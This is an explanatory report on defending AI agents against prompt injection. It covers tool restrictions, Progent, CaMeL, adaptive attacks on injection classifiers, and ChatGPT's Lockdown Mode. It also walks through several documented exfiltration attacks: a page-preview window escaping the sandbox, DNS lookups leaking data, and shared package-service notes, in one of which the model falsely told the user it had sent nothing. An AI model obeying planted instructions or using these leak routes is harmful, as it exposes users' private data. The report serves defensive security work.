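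The first is that the model may be unable to determine in advance which tools it needs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page. Until the agent opens the list, it can't determine whether the tasks involve email, payments or a calendar. If the filter keeps too few tools, the agent can't finish, and if it keeps them all, it gives no protection. The fixed AgentDojo attack also succeeded most often on requests like this, which leave the choice of action to outside text. Against an undefended GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 87.5 percent of such cases, compared with at most 63.9 percent for more specific requests.

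The second weakness is that the tools needed for the task may be enough to carry out the attack. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent must be able to read files and make payments. An attacker can then use text planted in the bill to direct a payment to their own account. In 17 percent of AgentDojo's test cases, the task's tools were enough for the attack.

A long conversation can create the same problem. Planted text might tell the agent to wait until the user requests a task that needs the same tool as the attack, and then act. AgentDojo didn't test this, but an operator could prevent it by clearing the agent's context between tasks.

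*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which applies the idea to coding agents. Before an agent reads any of the project's files, CapScope sets a limit on what the agent may do. Helper agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

### Rules on what a tool may do

Removing a tool blocks its legitimate uses as well as its harmful ones. For example, an agent without an email tool can't send mail to a thief, but it can't send mail to a colleague either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

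*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) added such a check. It compares every tool call with a list of rules about the tool and its arguments, such as the recipient of a message, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A model reads the user's request and writes the first rule, which allows the agent to search only for an email from Alice with that subject line.
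2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that let the agent read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. Once the agent has found the Slack name, the model narrows the last rule to allow messages to that account only. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
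4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent goes on to post the summary.

To decide whether an update needs approval, Progent tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where P is the current list of rules, P′ is the proposed list, and A is the set of all tool calls a list allows. The formula means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, searches for a call that would pass the new rules but not the old. If it finds one, the update adds a permission.

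Code therefore enforces the rules and the distinction between adding and removing permissions, but the rules depend on a model's judgement, and new permissions depend on whoever approves them. A model that misreads the request can write a rule that is too permissive, and Progent will enforce it as written.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered attack success from 39.9 percent without a defence to 1.0 percent, and it maintained utility both with and without attacks. Rules written from the user's request alone, with no later updates, lowered attack success to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from decisions made before the agent read anything an attacker could have written.

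Shi and colleagues included the tool filter in the same comparison. It let more attacks succeed than Progent did and lost more utility, because it could only keep or remove whole tools. The 2024 result was more favourable to the filter, as utility under attack had risen.

In the main test, Progent approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent attack success rate therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules, not the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each proposed addition, attack success fell to zero, but that reviewer was alert to security and refused, for instance, to let the agent send money without limits on who could receive it. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so a careful user would rarely have been interrupted.

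Shi and colleagues also left out two attacker goals in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could change its information, and that a person couldn't spot the deception either. Their reasoning is fair, but the omission excludes a kind of attack that tool restrictions can't prevent, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. Progent also doesn't cover attacks on the text of an answer, such as the false warnings in Gemini's email summaries.

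On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules by hand, the rate fell to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text might cause the model that updates Progent's rules to loosen them. Shi and colleagues tested this with text that told the model to allow every tool, and again approved all the updates automatically. Attack success rose only slightly. An operator could prevent such loosening by refusing all new permissions, but the agent then couldn't complete tasks like Alice's list, which require permissions it doesn't start with.

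### Permission levels in MiniScope

MiniScope restricts an agent through the permissions that online services already use. Many services use OAuth, a standard that gives a program a token listing what it may do. A broad permission can include narrower ones. For example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses these relationships to rank permissions, then calculates the set with the lowest weight under a scheme that weights permissions differently.

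The ranking can't settle every choice. Suppose an agent could deliver a document with permission either to share files from one folder or to send email. Neither permission includes the other, so neither is plainly smaller, and the result depends on the weights someone has assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is a single best answer.

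The service that receives the token enforces the limit, so it still holds if an attacker takes complete control of the agent. But the limit can't be more specific than the permissions the service offers. If a mail service has a single permission for sending mail to anybody, an agent that needs to write to a colleague can also write to a stranger, and a rule like Progent's would have to restrict the recipients.

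### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Rules on tools leave one model to read the stranger's text and decide what to do next. Two other designs divide that work.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent into a trusted part with the user's full permissions and an untrusted part with few or none.

1. The trusted agent searches the web. Code stores the page it finds and gives the agent only a label, such as DATA1.
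2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract the date and place from DATA1.
3. The untrusted agent reads the page and answers. Code stores the answers under two more labels.
4. The trusted agent writes an email that contains the labels, and code replaces them with the stored text.
5. Before the email goes out, code warns the user that it contains text from an untrusted source and asks whether to send it.

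An instruction hidden in the page reaches only the untrusted agent, which has no mail tool. The warning in the last step deals with a subtler attack, which Kim and colleagues call data injection. In this attack, the page contains no instruction but gives a phishing link as the conference's address. An agent that simply does as its user asked would pass the link on.

Code enforces the separation, the labels and the warnings, but the plan still depends on the trusted agent's judgement, and the user has to judge how to respond to a warning. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust. Kim and colleagues did this by hand.

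Kim and colleagues tested the design on a version of AgentDojo with some tasks rewritten and data injection added, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the Progent study. Without the defence, at least one attack succeeded on 39.2 to 81.4 percent of tasks, depending on the model. With the defence, no attack succeeded on any of the four models. But they counted an attack as blocked whenever the user received a warning, so the rate would be zero in practice only if users refused every harmful request. The table shows how often four designs would interrupt a user.

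| Design | Warnings per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 81.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which warns when one application unexpectedly calls another | 0.04 | 72.2% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | 1.49 | 0% |
| Agent that asks before every tool call | 4.11 | 0% |

Prompt Flow Integrity asks for approval far less often than an agent that requests permission for everything, but a user would still see about three warnings for every two tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve warnings blindly, and the study didn't test how real users would respond.

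Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 81.4 percent for an ordinary agent, although the ordinary agent completed only 12.4 percent without also falling for an attack. About three-quarters of the failures occurred because the trusted agent misused the labels or asked the untrusted agent badly worded questions, so models trained to work this way might do better. Each task also took 63 percent longer and cost 88 percent more with Prompt Flow Integrity.

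CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, makes a stricter division. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an implementation of Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to invite Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. The planning model sees only that request and writes a short program to fetch the page, extract an email address and invite that address. The reading model has no tools. It receives the page and returns an address, which the program passes to the invitation tool.

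If Dora's page contains an instruction to send a phishing link to a colleague, the instruction can't add a step, because the program was complete before anyone opened the page. The page could still supply the attacker's address, and the agent would then invite the attacker. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a rule can stop untrusted data from reaching a sensitive action, but here that rule would also block what the user wanted.

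CaMeL uses code to enforce the order of the steps, do the tracking and apply the rules. It still relies on the planning model to write a sensible program, the reading model to extract the right address, and people to write rules that fit the job.

Studies disagree about how much utility CaMeL loses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is much more secure than the tool filter on AgentDojo, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL gives strong security and was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it lost the most utility on four of the five models they tested. Their result is the better guide to its relative loss of utility, because they ran all ten defences on the same tasks.

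*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as lost utility. It also says that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The main AgentDojo attack uses the same wording every time, so a defence can score well by recognising that wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tested published defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. According to Ma and colleagues, these attackers got past many of the defences more than 90 percent of the time when they had access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. Ma and colleagues consider this a valuable worst-case test, but one that is hard to repeat because people often had to help write the attacks.

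AutoDojo automates a weaker attacker, who knows neither the defence nor the user's exact request. In each of six rounds, a language model writes a planted message, receives only the message's success rate as feedback, and generates an explanation for the result to use in writing the next one. The table compares the fixed attack with this adaptive one on agents that used GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
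|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens the text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens the text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan, and a model also looks for suspicious instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in the test but failed in more than a quarter of cases against the adaptive attack. It recognises text that resembles an instruction, so an attacker can evade it by disguising an instruction as ordinary data. This was easiest when the user had left the choice of action open, because an extra item on a to-do list, for example, looks just like the others. On those tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 54.2 percent of the time.

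Five defences nearly stopped the fixed attack on GPT-4o mini. Adapting the attack's text made it more successful against four of them but not against Progent, where the adaptive attack still succeeded in 7.7 percent of cases. Progent's developers measured a success rate of 1.0 percent in their own test, but they used a different model and different attacks.

Rewording can't restore a missing tool, because the success of an attack depends on two separate things:

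attack success = share of cases where the needed tools remain × share of those cases where the model carries out the attack

Better wording can raise only the chance that the model carries out an attack when the tools it needs are available. Suppose a tool filter keeps exactly the tools each AgentDojo task requires. The attacker's tools then remain in 17 percent of cases. If the model carries out the attack in 44 percent of those, the overall success rate is about 7.5 percent, which is what Debenedetti and colleagues measured. A message that always persuaded the model would raise the rate only to 17 percent. A classifier doesn't impose this limit, because the model still has every tool available when a message gets past it.

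The ceiling holds only if the attacker can't influence which tools remain. DRIFT relies partly on a model that reads the untrusted text while the agent works, and Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally did better against defences with a learned component of this kind. The adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on all three models they give figures for. A system that asks the user for new permissions has a similar weakness, since an attacker can try to make a harmful request look like part of the task.

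Enforced limits also kept attack success from surging on open-ended requests. Under Progent and DRIFT, attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time on every type of request, partly because both systems often allowed only read-only tools when the user hadn't said what to do. The same limit would stop the agent from carrying out genuine items on a to-do list until it received more permissions. When there was no attack, DRIFT lowered utility by 18 points on GPT-4o mini, while Progent lowered it by no more than 7 points on any model.

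### Whether better models make restrictions less useful

Restrictions have less to prevent with newer models, which resist the fixed attack much better. Shi and colleagues ran Progent with several models on the same tests. It cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, and from 6.8 to 0.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. In both cases, Progent stopped more than 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

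Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded even less often against Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.3 percent of the time with no defence. Restrictions could not lower that rate much, but they still made the agent less useful. DRIFT cut the share of tasks Haiku completed when it was not under attack from 70.2 to 45.6 percent. On these figures alone, DRIFT would be a poor choice for most users of that model.

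However, the fixed attack's 0.3 percent success rate against Haiku with no defence understates the danger from a persistent attacker. The adaptive attack succeeded five times as often, 1.5 percent of the time, even with DRIFT installed. Haiku is also a small model, and Ma and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

Even at a 0.3 percent success rate, someone who sends 10,000 malicious emails could expect about 30 successes if each has the same chance. That may be too many for an agent that can move money. If the agent never makes payments, removing its payment tool would prevent all of those thefts without taking away anything its user needs, however well the model resists attacks. Separating the planner from the reader is harder to justify with a resistant model, because it makes the agent much less useful and the user may have to answer frequent warnings. It makes most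 sense where a single mistake would do serious harm and the agent needs both strangers' text and a dangerous tool to do its job.

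## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and how it was bypassed

Most of the defences tested on AgentDojo are prototypes, but ChatGPT users can turn on a comparable restriction, Lockdown Mode, in their settings. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and from 4 June extended it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Lockdown Mode disables live browsing and several other functions, which leaves an attacker who misleads the model fewer ways to get the user's data out.

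In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the mode is for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it. The mode defends against attackers who plant prompt injections in content to steal data. It does little to stop a caller from getting forbidden answers or a rival from copying the model.

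### What the mode turns off and leaves on

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists these restrictions:

| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display images or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research, which compiles a report from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
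| Network access for code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users cannot approve it |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |

Each of these functions can send data to outside servers, as Copilot's image display did in EchoLeak. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025 that a malicious email could make the deep research agent take sensitive information from a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside server.

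OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they are enforced rather than learned. It disabled some functions completely because it could not otherwise give strong guarantees that data would be safe.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, image generation, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on the user's conversations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps whatever network access it had. Memory and uploaded files can both bring planted instructions into a conversation, though they don't send data to a stranger by themselves.

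On a personal account, the user can turn the mode off for a single chat by clicking a label beside the message box. This makes the restrictions less inconvenient, but a planted instruction could make ChatGPT tell the user to turn the mode off, just as Gemini gave the reader a false warning with a number to phone. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators assign the mode to people as a role. Its restrictions then apply even to functions that a person's other roles would allow.

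### Why cached browsing stops a leak but not an injection

Suppose a user has pasted a confidential contract into ChatGPT and asks it to look up a supplier. An attacker has planted an instruction on the supplier's page for the model to open a link to the attacker's site, with the contract price added to the end of the address.

1. ChatGPT reads a stored copy of the supplier's page, which includes the planted instruction.
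2. The model obeys and asks for the attacker's address, with the price in it.
3. The browsing tool looks for that address among OpenAI's stored pages and doesn't find it. The attacker's server receives nothing.

With live browsing, the third step could have sent the address to the attacker's server, although ordinary ChatGPT has other safeguards against leaks through web addresses. According to OpenAI, browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside the company's network.

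The injection still succeeded in the second step, and a different instruction could have made the model recommend the supplier or misstate the contract's terms. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode would therefore not stop an injection from putting a false security warning in a summary, because doing so needs no outgoing request.

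Cached browsing also makes ChatGPT less useful. Search results may be out of date or missing, which matters to someone checking today's share price or looking for a security fix released this morning.

### How OpenAI ranks apps by risk

Apps connect ChatGPT to outside services such as mail and file storage. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services, and actions that change something in them, when either conflicts with its protections. It also disables ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents.

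Organisations have more choice because some of their work depends on apps. Their administrators decide which apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI gives them a ranking by the risk of a leak.

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders may see the result | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people see the result | Medium |
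| Reading through a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing |
| Searching an index that the administrator manages | Medium |

Writing is riskier because others may be able to see what was written. If planted text makes ChatGPT post a secret as a comment on a public software project, the attacker can read the comment. An entry in a calendar that only colleagues can open is much less useful to an outsider.

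Reading can leak data too, if the attacker runs the app. A search request sends the search terms to the app's operator, and those terms could include a secret. Reading from a trusted mailbox doesn't have this problem, but it puts private messages into the conversation, where planted text could get the model to send them out by another route.

The ranking treats each action separately, but a leak usually takes two actions, one to fetch the secret and one to send it. If an administrator lets ChatGPT both read mail and post in a channel that customers can see, the combination creates a risk that neither action poses alone. OpenAI addressed the same kind of problem when it removed the ability to combine logprobs with logit bias.

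### Elevated Risk labels and the default settings

On the same day as Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain functions in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. A developer who gives Codex internet access, for example, sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. The label does not restrict the functions. OpenAI plans to remove it from a function once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

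Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode, having long argued for this kind of limit. Of the three parts of his "lethal trifecta", he considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also liked that the mode doesn't rely on an AI system to detect attacks, since a clever enough attack can subvert that system as well.

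Willison reasoned that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI has not put it that way, but it wrote in its announcement that some network functions introduce risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, which supports his conclusion. Ordinary ChatGPT does have defences, including sandboxes and monitoring, but Willison's reasoning suggests that a determined attacker may get past them.

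Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, defending the mode as a worthwhile tradeoff for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. This leaves users to judge their own risk, and an accountant with clients' tax records may not think of themselves as a target.

OpenAI expects Lockdown Mode to reduce risk substantially but does not promise that it will prevent every leak. It says data could still get out through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of functions, or newly discovered techniques.

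### The bypass through page previews

In February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT also gained a preview for web pages. When an answer contains a page's code, the user can see the page inside the chat. The preview runs code that an attacker may have influenced, so OpenAI put it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that kept the page away from the rest of the application. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) explains that the preview also needed the user's permission before it contacted an outside address.

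Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point found a gap in these controls. A previewed page could open a new window without triggering the permission request, and the sandbox's settings let that window run outside the sandbox. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the window's contents were then free of the preview's restrictions, so an attacker could bypass Lockdown Mode.

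Check Point demonstrated the theft with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and share. In a desktop version of ChatGPT, the malicious GPT sent the victim's messages to the researchers' server during the chat, without requiring a click or showing a warning. In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview, according to *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026).

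An attacker could also use the window to deceive the user. The researchers made it display a fake ChatGPT update, with the application's icon, offering a malicious download. They could also sign the user out of the main window, which would let an attacker show a fake login page. An attack could begin with a malicious GPT, a prompt that the victim pasted in, or a shared conversation.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had fixed the flaw, and Check Point confirmed that the method no longer worked before publishing its report on 5 November. Antipov (2026) writes in *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции* that the researchers reported no real attacks. Duggan notes that nobody has said how long the gap existed, but it can't have been much more than seven months, since the preview dates only from February.

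OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the preview's permission to open windows. That is better than improving the request for approval, which covered one way of opening a window but missed another. Without the permission, a page can't open a window either way. Few people previewing a page will miss the function, so the original permission was broader than the preview needed.

In late October the company Parameter Labs described another serious flaw in the preview, in which a shared ChatGPT link could give an attacker control of the victim's account after a single click on a preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different but affected the same component.

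Check Point concluded that a company's controls on AI are only as strong as the application around the model, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Check Point sells security products to such companies, but its evidence supports the conclusion. The preview was ordinary web software with an ordinary flaw in its sandbox settings, which better training of the model would not have corrected.

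### Two leaks from ChatGPT's code sandbox

Check Point had already reported two other leaks from ChatGPT in 2026. Both reports were about the separate sandbox where ChatGPT runs programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, and not about a Lockdown Mode bypass.

The first involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups. A lookup can carry data because DNS passes the requested name to the server responsible for it. If an attacker runs that server, a program can send the attacker a piece of a secret by including it in the name it looks up. Replies could travel back the same way, so the researchers could also run commands inside the sandbox.

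In one demonstration, a custom GPT acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an ordinary-looking assessment. Meanwhile, the name and the assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the user got no warning because the model assumed that the sandbox could not send data out. Asking the model would therefore be a poor way to check that such a restriction works.

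OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. Check Point's report does not mention the mode, so it is not evidence of how the mode would have performed. This sandbox still matters to Lockdown Mode users, however, because ChatGPT can analyse the files they upload even in that mode.

The second report, which Check Point Research's *AI Research* dates to 8 September, concerned a service inside OpenAI's network. Programs in the sandbox sometimes need extra software packages. OpenAI supplied these through an internal service so that the sandbox would not need internet access. But the service also let programs attach notes to the items it stored, and a program running for one account could read notes left by another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how the attack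 used this:

1. The attacker leaves a command in a note on the package service.
2. The victim pastes in a malicious prompt, or opens a shared conversation that contains one. It tells ChatGPT to check the service for commands.
3. The victim asks an ordinary question. ChatGPT answers it but also carries out the command, which in the demonstration was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account.
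4. ChatGPT leaves the email in another note, and the attacker collects it from their own account.

The data could reach the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since shut down the package service. eSecurity Planet points out that the amount of data at risk depended on which apps the victim had connected, so disconnecting unused apps would have limited the loss. Lockdown Mode turns off live connections on personal accounts, which might have kept the attack from reaching the mailbox. Neither outlet reports a test of this, or of whether conversation text could still have leaked.

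### Forbidden functions and permitted ones

OpenAI presents Lockdown Mode to users mainly as a list of functions that it turns off or limits. Brinsa observed that page previews were not on the list. The repair made adding them to the list less important, but the omission shows how a list of forbidden functions covers only the dangers its makers have thought of and can become outdated whenever the product gains a function.

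The alternative is to forbid everything except what is on the list, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends. The new preview would then have stayed off in Lockdown Mode until someone at OpenAI approved it. This might not have prevented the leak, because OpenAI had recognised that previews were risky and built a sandbox for them, so a reviewer could easily have approved the feature with the flaw in it. But someone would have had to consider whether people in Lockdown Mode needed previews at all.

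A list of permitted destinations can protect better than a list of permitted functions, because it applies to any function that tries to make a connection. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of data theft from agents, compares it with two other defences. Whoever writes a rule telling the model which kinds of disclosure to avoid has to anticipate how an attacker will word the request. A filter that inspects outgoing data can miss a secret if the attacker has the model encode it. A list of permitted destinations stops data going to an unknown server whatever the data looks like. *The Framing Gap* considers one other approach similarly robust, which is to keep the secret away from the part of the system that the attacker can influence.

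OpenAI already uses allowlists in some of its products. Developers can specify the internet domains Codex may contact and the types of request it may send, and administrators choose which apps their colleagues can use in Lockdown Mode.

Check Point's findings also show how a list of permitted destinations can fail. Blocking ordinary connections from the code sandbox did not block DNS lookups, so a list has to cover every kind of traffic. The sandbox was supposed to reach the package service, but that service could store messages as well as deliver software, so an operator has to examine what each permitted destination can do. Where the list is enforced also matters. The preview's window opened on the user's own computer, so a list enforced only on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped it from sending data.

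A list of permitted destinations also works poorly for open-ended research, because someone studying an unfamiliar subject can't name in advance every website they will need. Cached browsing partly solves this by letting ChatGPT read pages from many sites while the browsing tool contacts only OpenAI's cache.

### The missing measurement

No published test appears to compare how often ChatGPT leaks data with Lockdown Mode on and off. OpenAI expects a substantial reduction but gives no figure, and Check Point showed that a bypass was possible but did not report how often it succeeded. For the routes that the mode closes, the best evidence that it works is its design, since a browsing tool that makes no live requests can't leak data through them.

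*Silent Egress* (2026) measured leaks from a different agent by watching its network traffic, which is more reliable than reading the agent's answers because an answer may look normal even when data has leaked. The researchers deliberately made the attacker's job easy, for example by placing the sensitive data directly in the model's input and giving the model only minimal standing instructions. They tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only leaks through web requests. They did not test DNS, so the method as they used it would have missed the leak that Check Point found in ChatGPT's code sandbox.

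The choice of routes would matter even more in a test of Lockdown Mode. Suppose testers had tried 1,000 planted instructions in August 2026, all designed to leak a secret through live browsing or a web image. With the mode on, they would probably have recorded no leaks, even though the route through the page preview was still open. A useful test would report each route separately and monitor the user's computer as well as OpenAI's servers. It would also count the ordinary tasks users could no longer complete, since OpenAI gives no figure for those either.

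## Designing a support-ticket summariser under least privilege

Lockdown Mode removes functions from a product that already has them, but a company building its own feature can leave them out from the start. Suppose a retailer wants a button that summarises a customer's ticket, so that support staff don't have to read 30 messages about a broken blender. The worker who clicks the button is the caller. The customer is a content author, and also the most likely attacker, because anyone can open a ticket.

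### The careless version

The quickest way to build the summariser is to connect a general-purpose assistant to the company's systems. The assistant logs in with an account that can read every ticket and customer record, issue refunds and send email. Staff type whatever they like into a chat box. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, browses the web, and displays links and images.

A customer reports that a blender won't start and adds a line in white text telling the model to email the names and addresses of the last ten customers to an outside account. The assistant has all the access it needs to do this. If the model follows the instruction when a worker asks for a summary, the email is sent and the worker sees an ordinary summary of a blender complaint.

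*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, gives three reasons an assistant can do damage. An assistant has excessive functionality if it can do things its job doesn't require, such as sending mail. It has excessive permissions if the account behind a function allows more than the function needs, such as a login that can change a database the assistant only needs to read. It has excessive autonomy if it takes serious actions without anyone's approval.

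OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email through a plugin that can also send it. A malicious message makes the assistant forward private mail to the attacker. Any one of three changes would prevent the theft: a plugin that can only read mail, a login that only permits reading, or a requirement that a person press "send". The carelessly designed ticket assistant has none of these protections. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

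The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026), written by six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, includes an invented scenario about a similar ticket system. A company adds a scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permission checks from when it started up, the attacker can use the agent's account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

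### Seven steps to a narrow button

In *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; updated January 2025), the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends restricting an application's access and execution rights to the necessary minimum. Doing this for the ticket button takes seven steps.

| Step | Attack it removes | Enforced? | What staff lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
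| 1. One ticket, read with the worker's own rights | Planted text that makes the model fetch other customers' records | Yes | Summaries across several tickets | Private data in this ticket |
| 2. Instructions held on the server | Staff giving the model their own instructions | Partly: code sets the instructions, but the model may not follow them | Follow-up questions | Instructions planted in the ticket |
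| 3. No tools | Refunds, emails and deletions triggered by the model | Yes | Automatic order look-ups | False summaries |
| 4. No memory | Planted text that carries over into later summaries | Yes | Reminders of a customer's earlier problems | Planted text in a summary that someone saves |
| 5. Fixed format, with at most 400 characters of free text | Long scams and bulk copying of data | Yes for format and length, no for truth | Detail on complicated tickets | A short lie or a phone number |
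| 6. Plain-text display | Clickable links, tracking images and code that runs in the browser | Yes | Formatting and clickable sources | An address that the worker copies by hand |
| 7. No outbound network | Leaks from the server through routes the other steps missed | Yes | Content from pages the customer links to | Data sent to the model's provider |

First, the worker's browser sends only the ticket's number. Code on the server checks that this worker may open the ticket, fetches it and puts its text into the request to the model, so the model never chooses which ticket to read. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends this arrangement, in which the application uses the session token that the user received at login and code looks up identifiers such as account numbers without involving the model. If developers give the model broad access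 and check each call afterwards, a single forgotten check gives an attacker access.

Giving the summariser only the worker's own rights still leaves its access too broad, because support staff can often open every ticket in the queue. Limiting it to one ticket therefore provides most of the protection. Code has to enforce both limits. Alt and colleagues warn against writing document-access rules into a model's instructions, because attackers can get around them.

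The second step removes the chat box, but a worker who wants a free chatbot could open a ticket and write a request in it. The fixed format in step five makes this much less useful.

Removing tools matters most because a language model has no separation between commands and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack that Pelrine and colleagues tried on their food-delivery assistant. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to use safeguards that don't depend on a language model to limit what the system can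 do.

He also recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges. This rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The retailer wouldn't let the writer of a ticket issue refunds or read other people's tickets, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while reading that ticket. Applied strictly, the rule would also keep the staff's internal notes from the model. The retailer can relax it for the summary button because the output goes only to a worker who may read the notes anyway.

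The fourth step has a loophole if the company saves the summaries and another model later reads them, perhaps to write a monthly report. NCC Group warns that a model's output is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text the model read. The company should therefore treat a saved summary as no more trustworthy than the customer's own words when the second model reads it.

The fixed format consists of a category from a list of eight, an urgency from a list of three, and up to 400 characters of free text. Code rejects anything else. Planted text can produce only 24 combinations of category and urgency, but it can still put a false message in the free text. For example, "Customer reports account breach. Call IT security on 555 0199 before opening this ticket" is 88 characters long. Removing the free text would prevent this, but the button would then sort tickets instead of summarising them.

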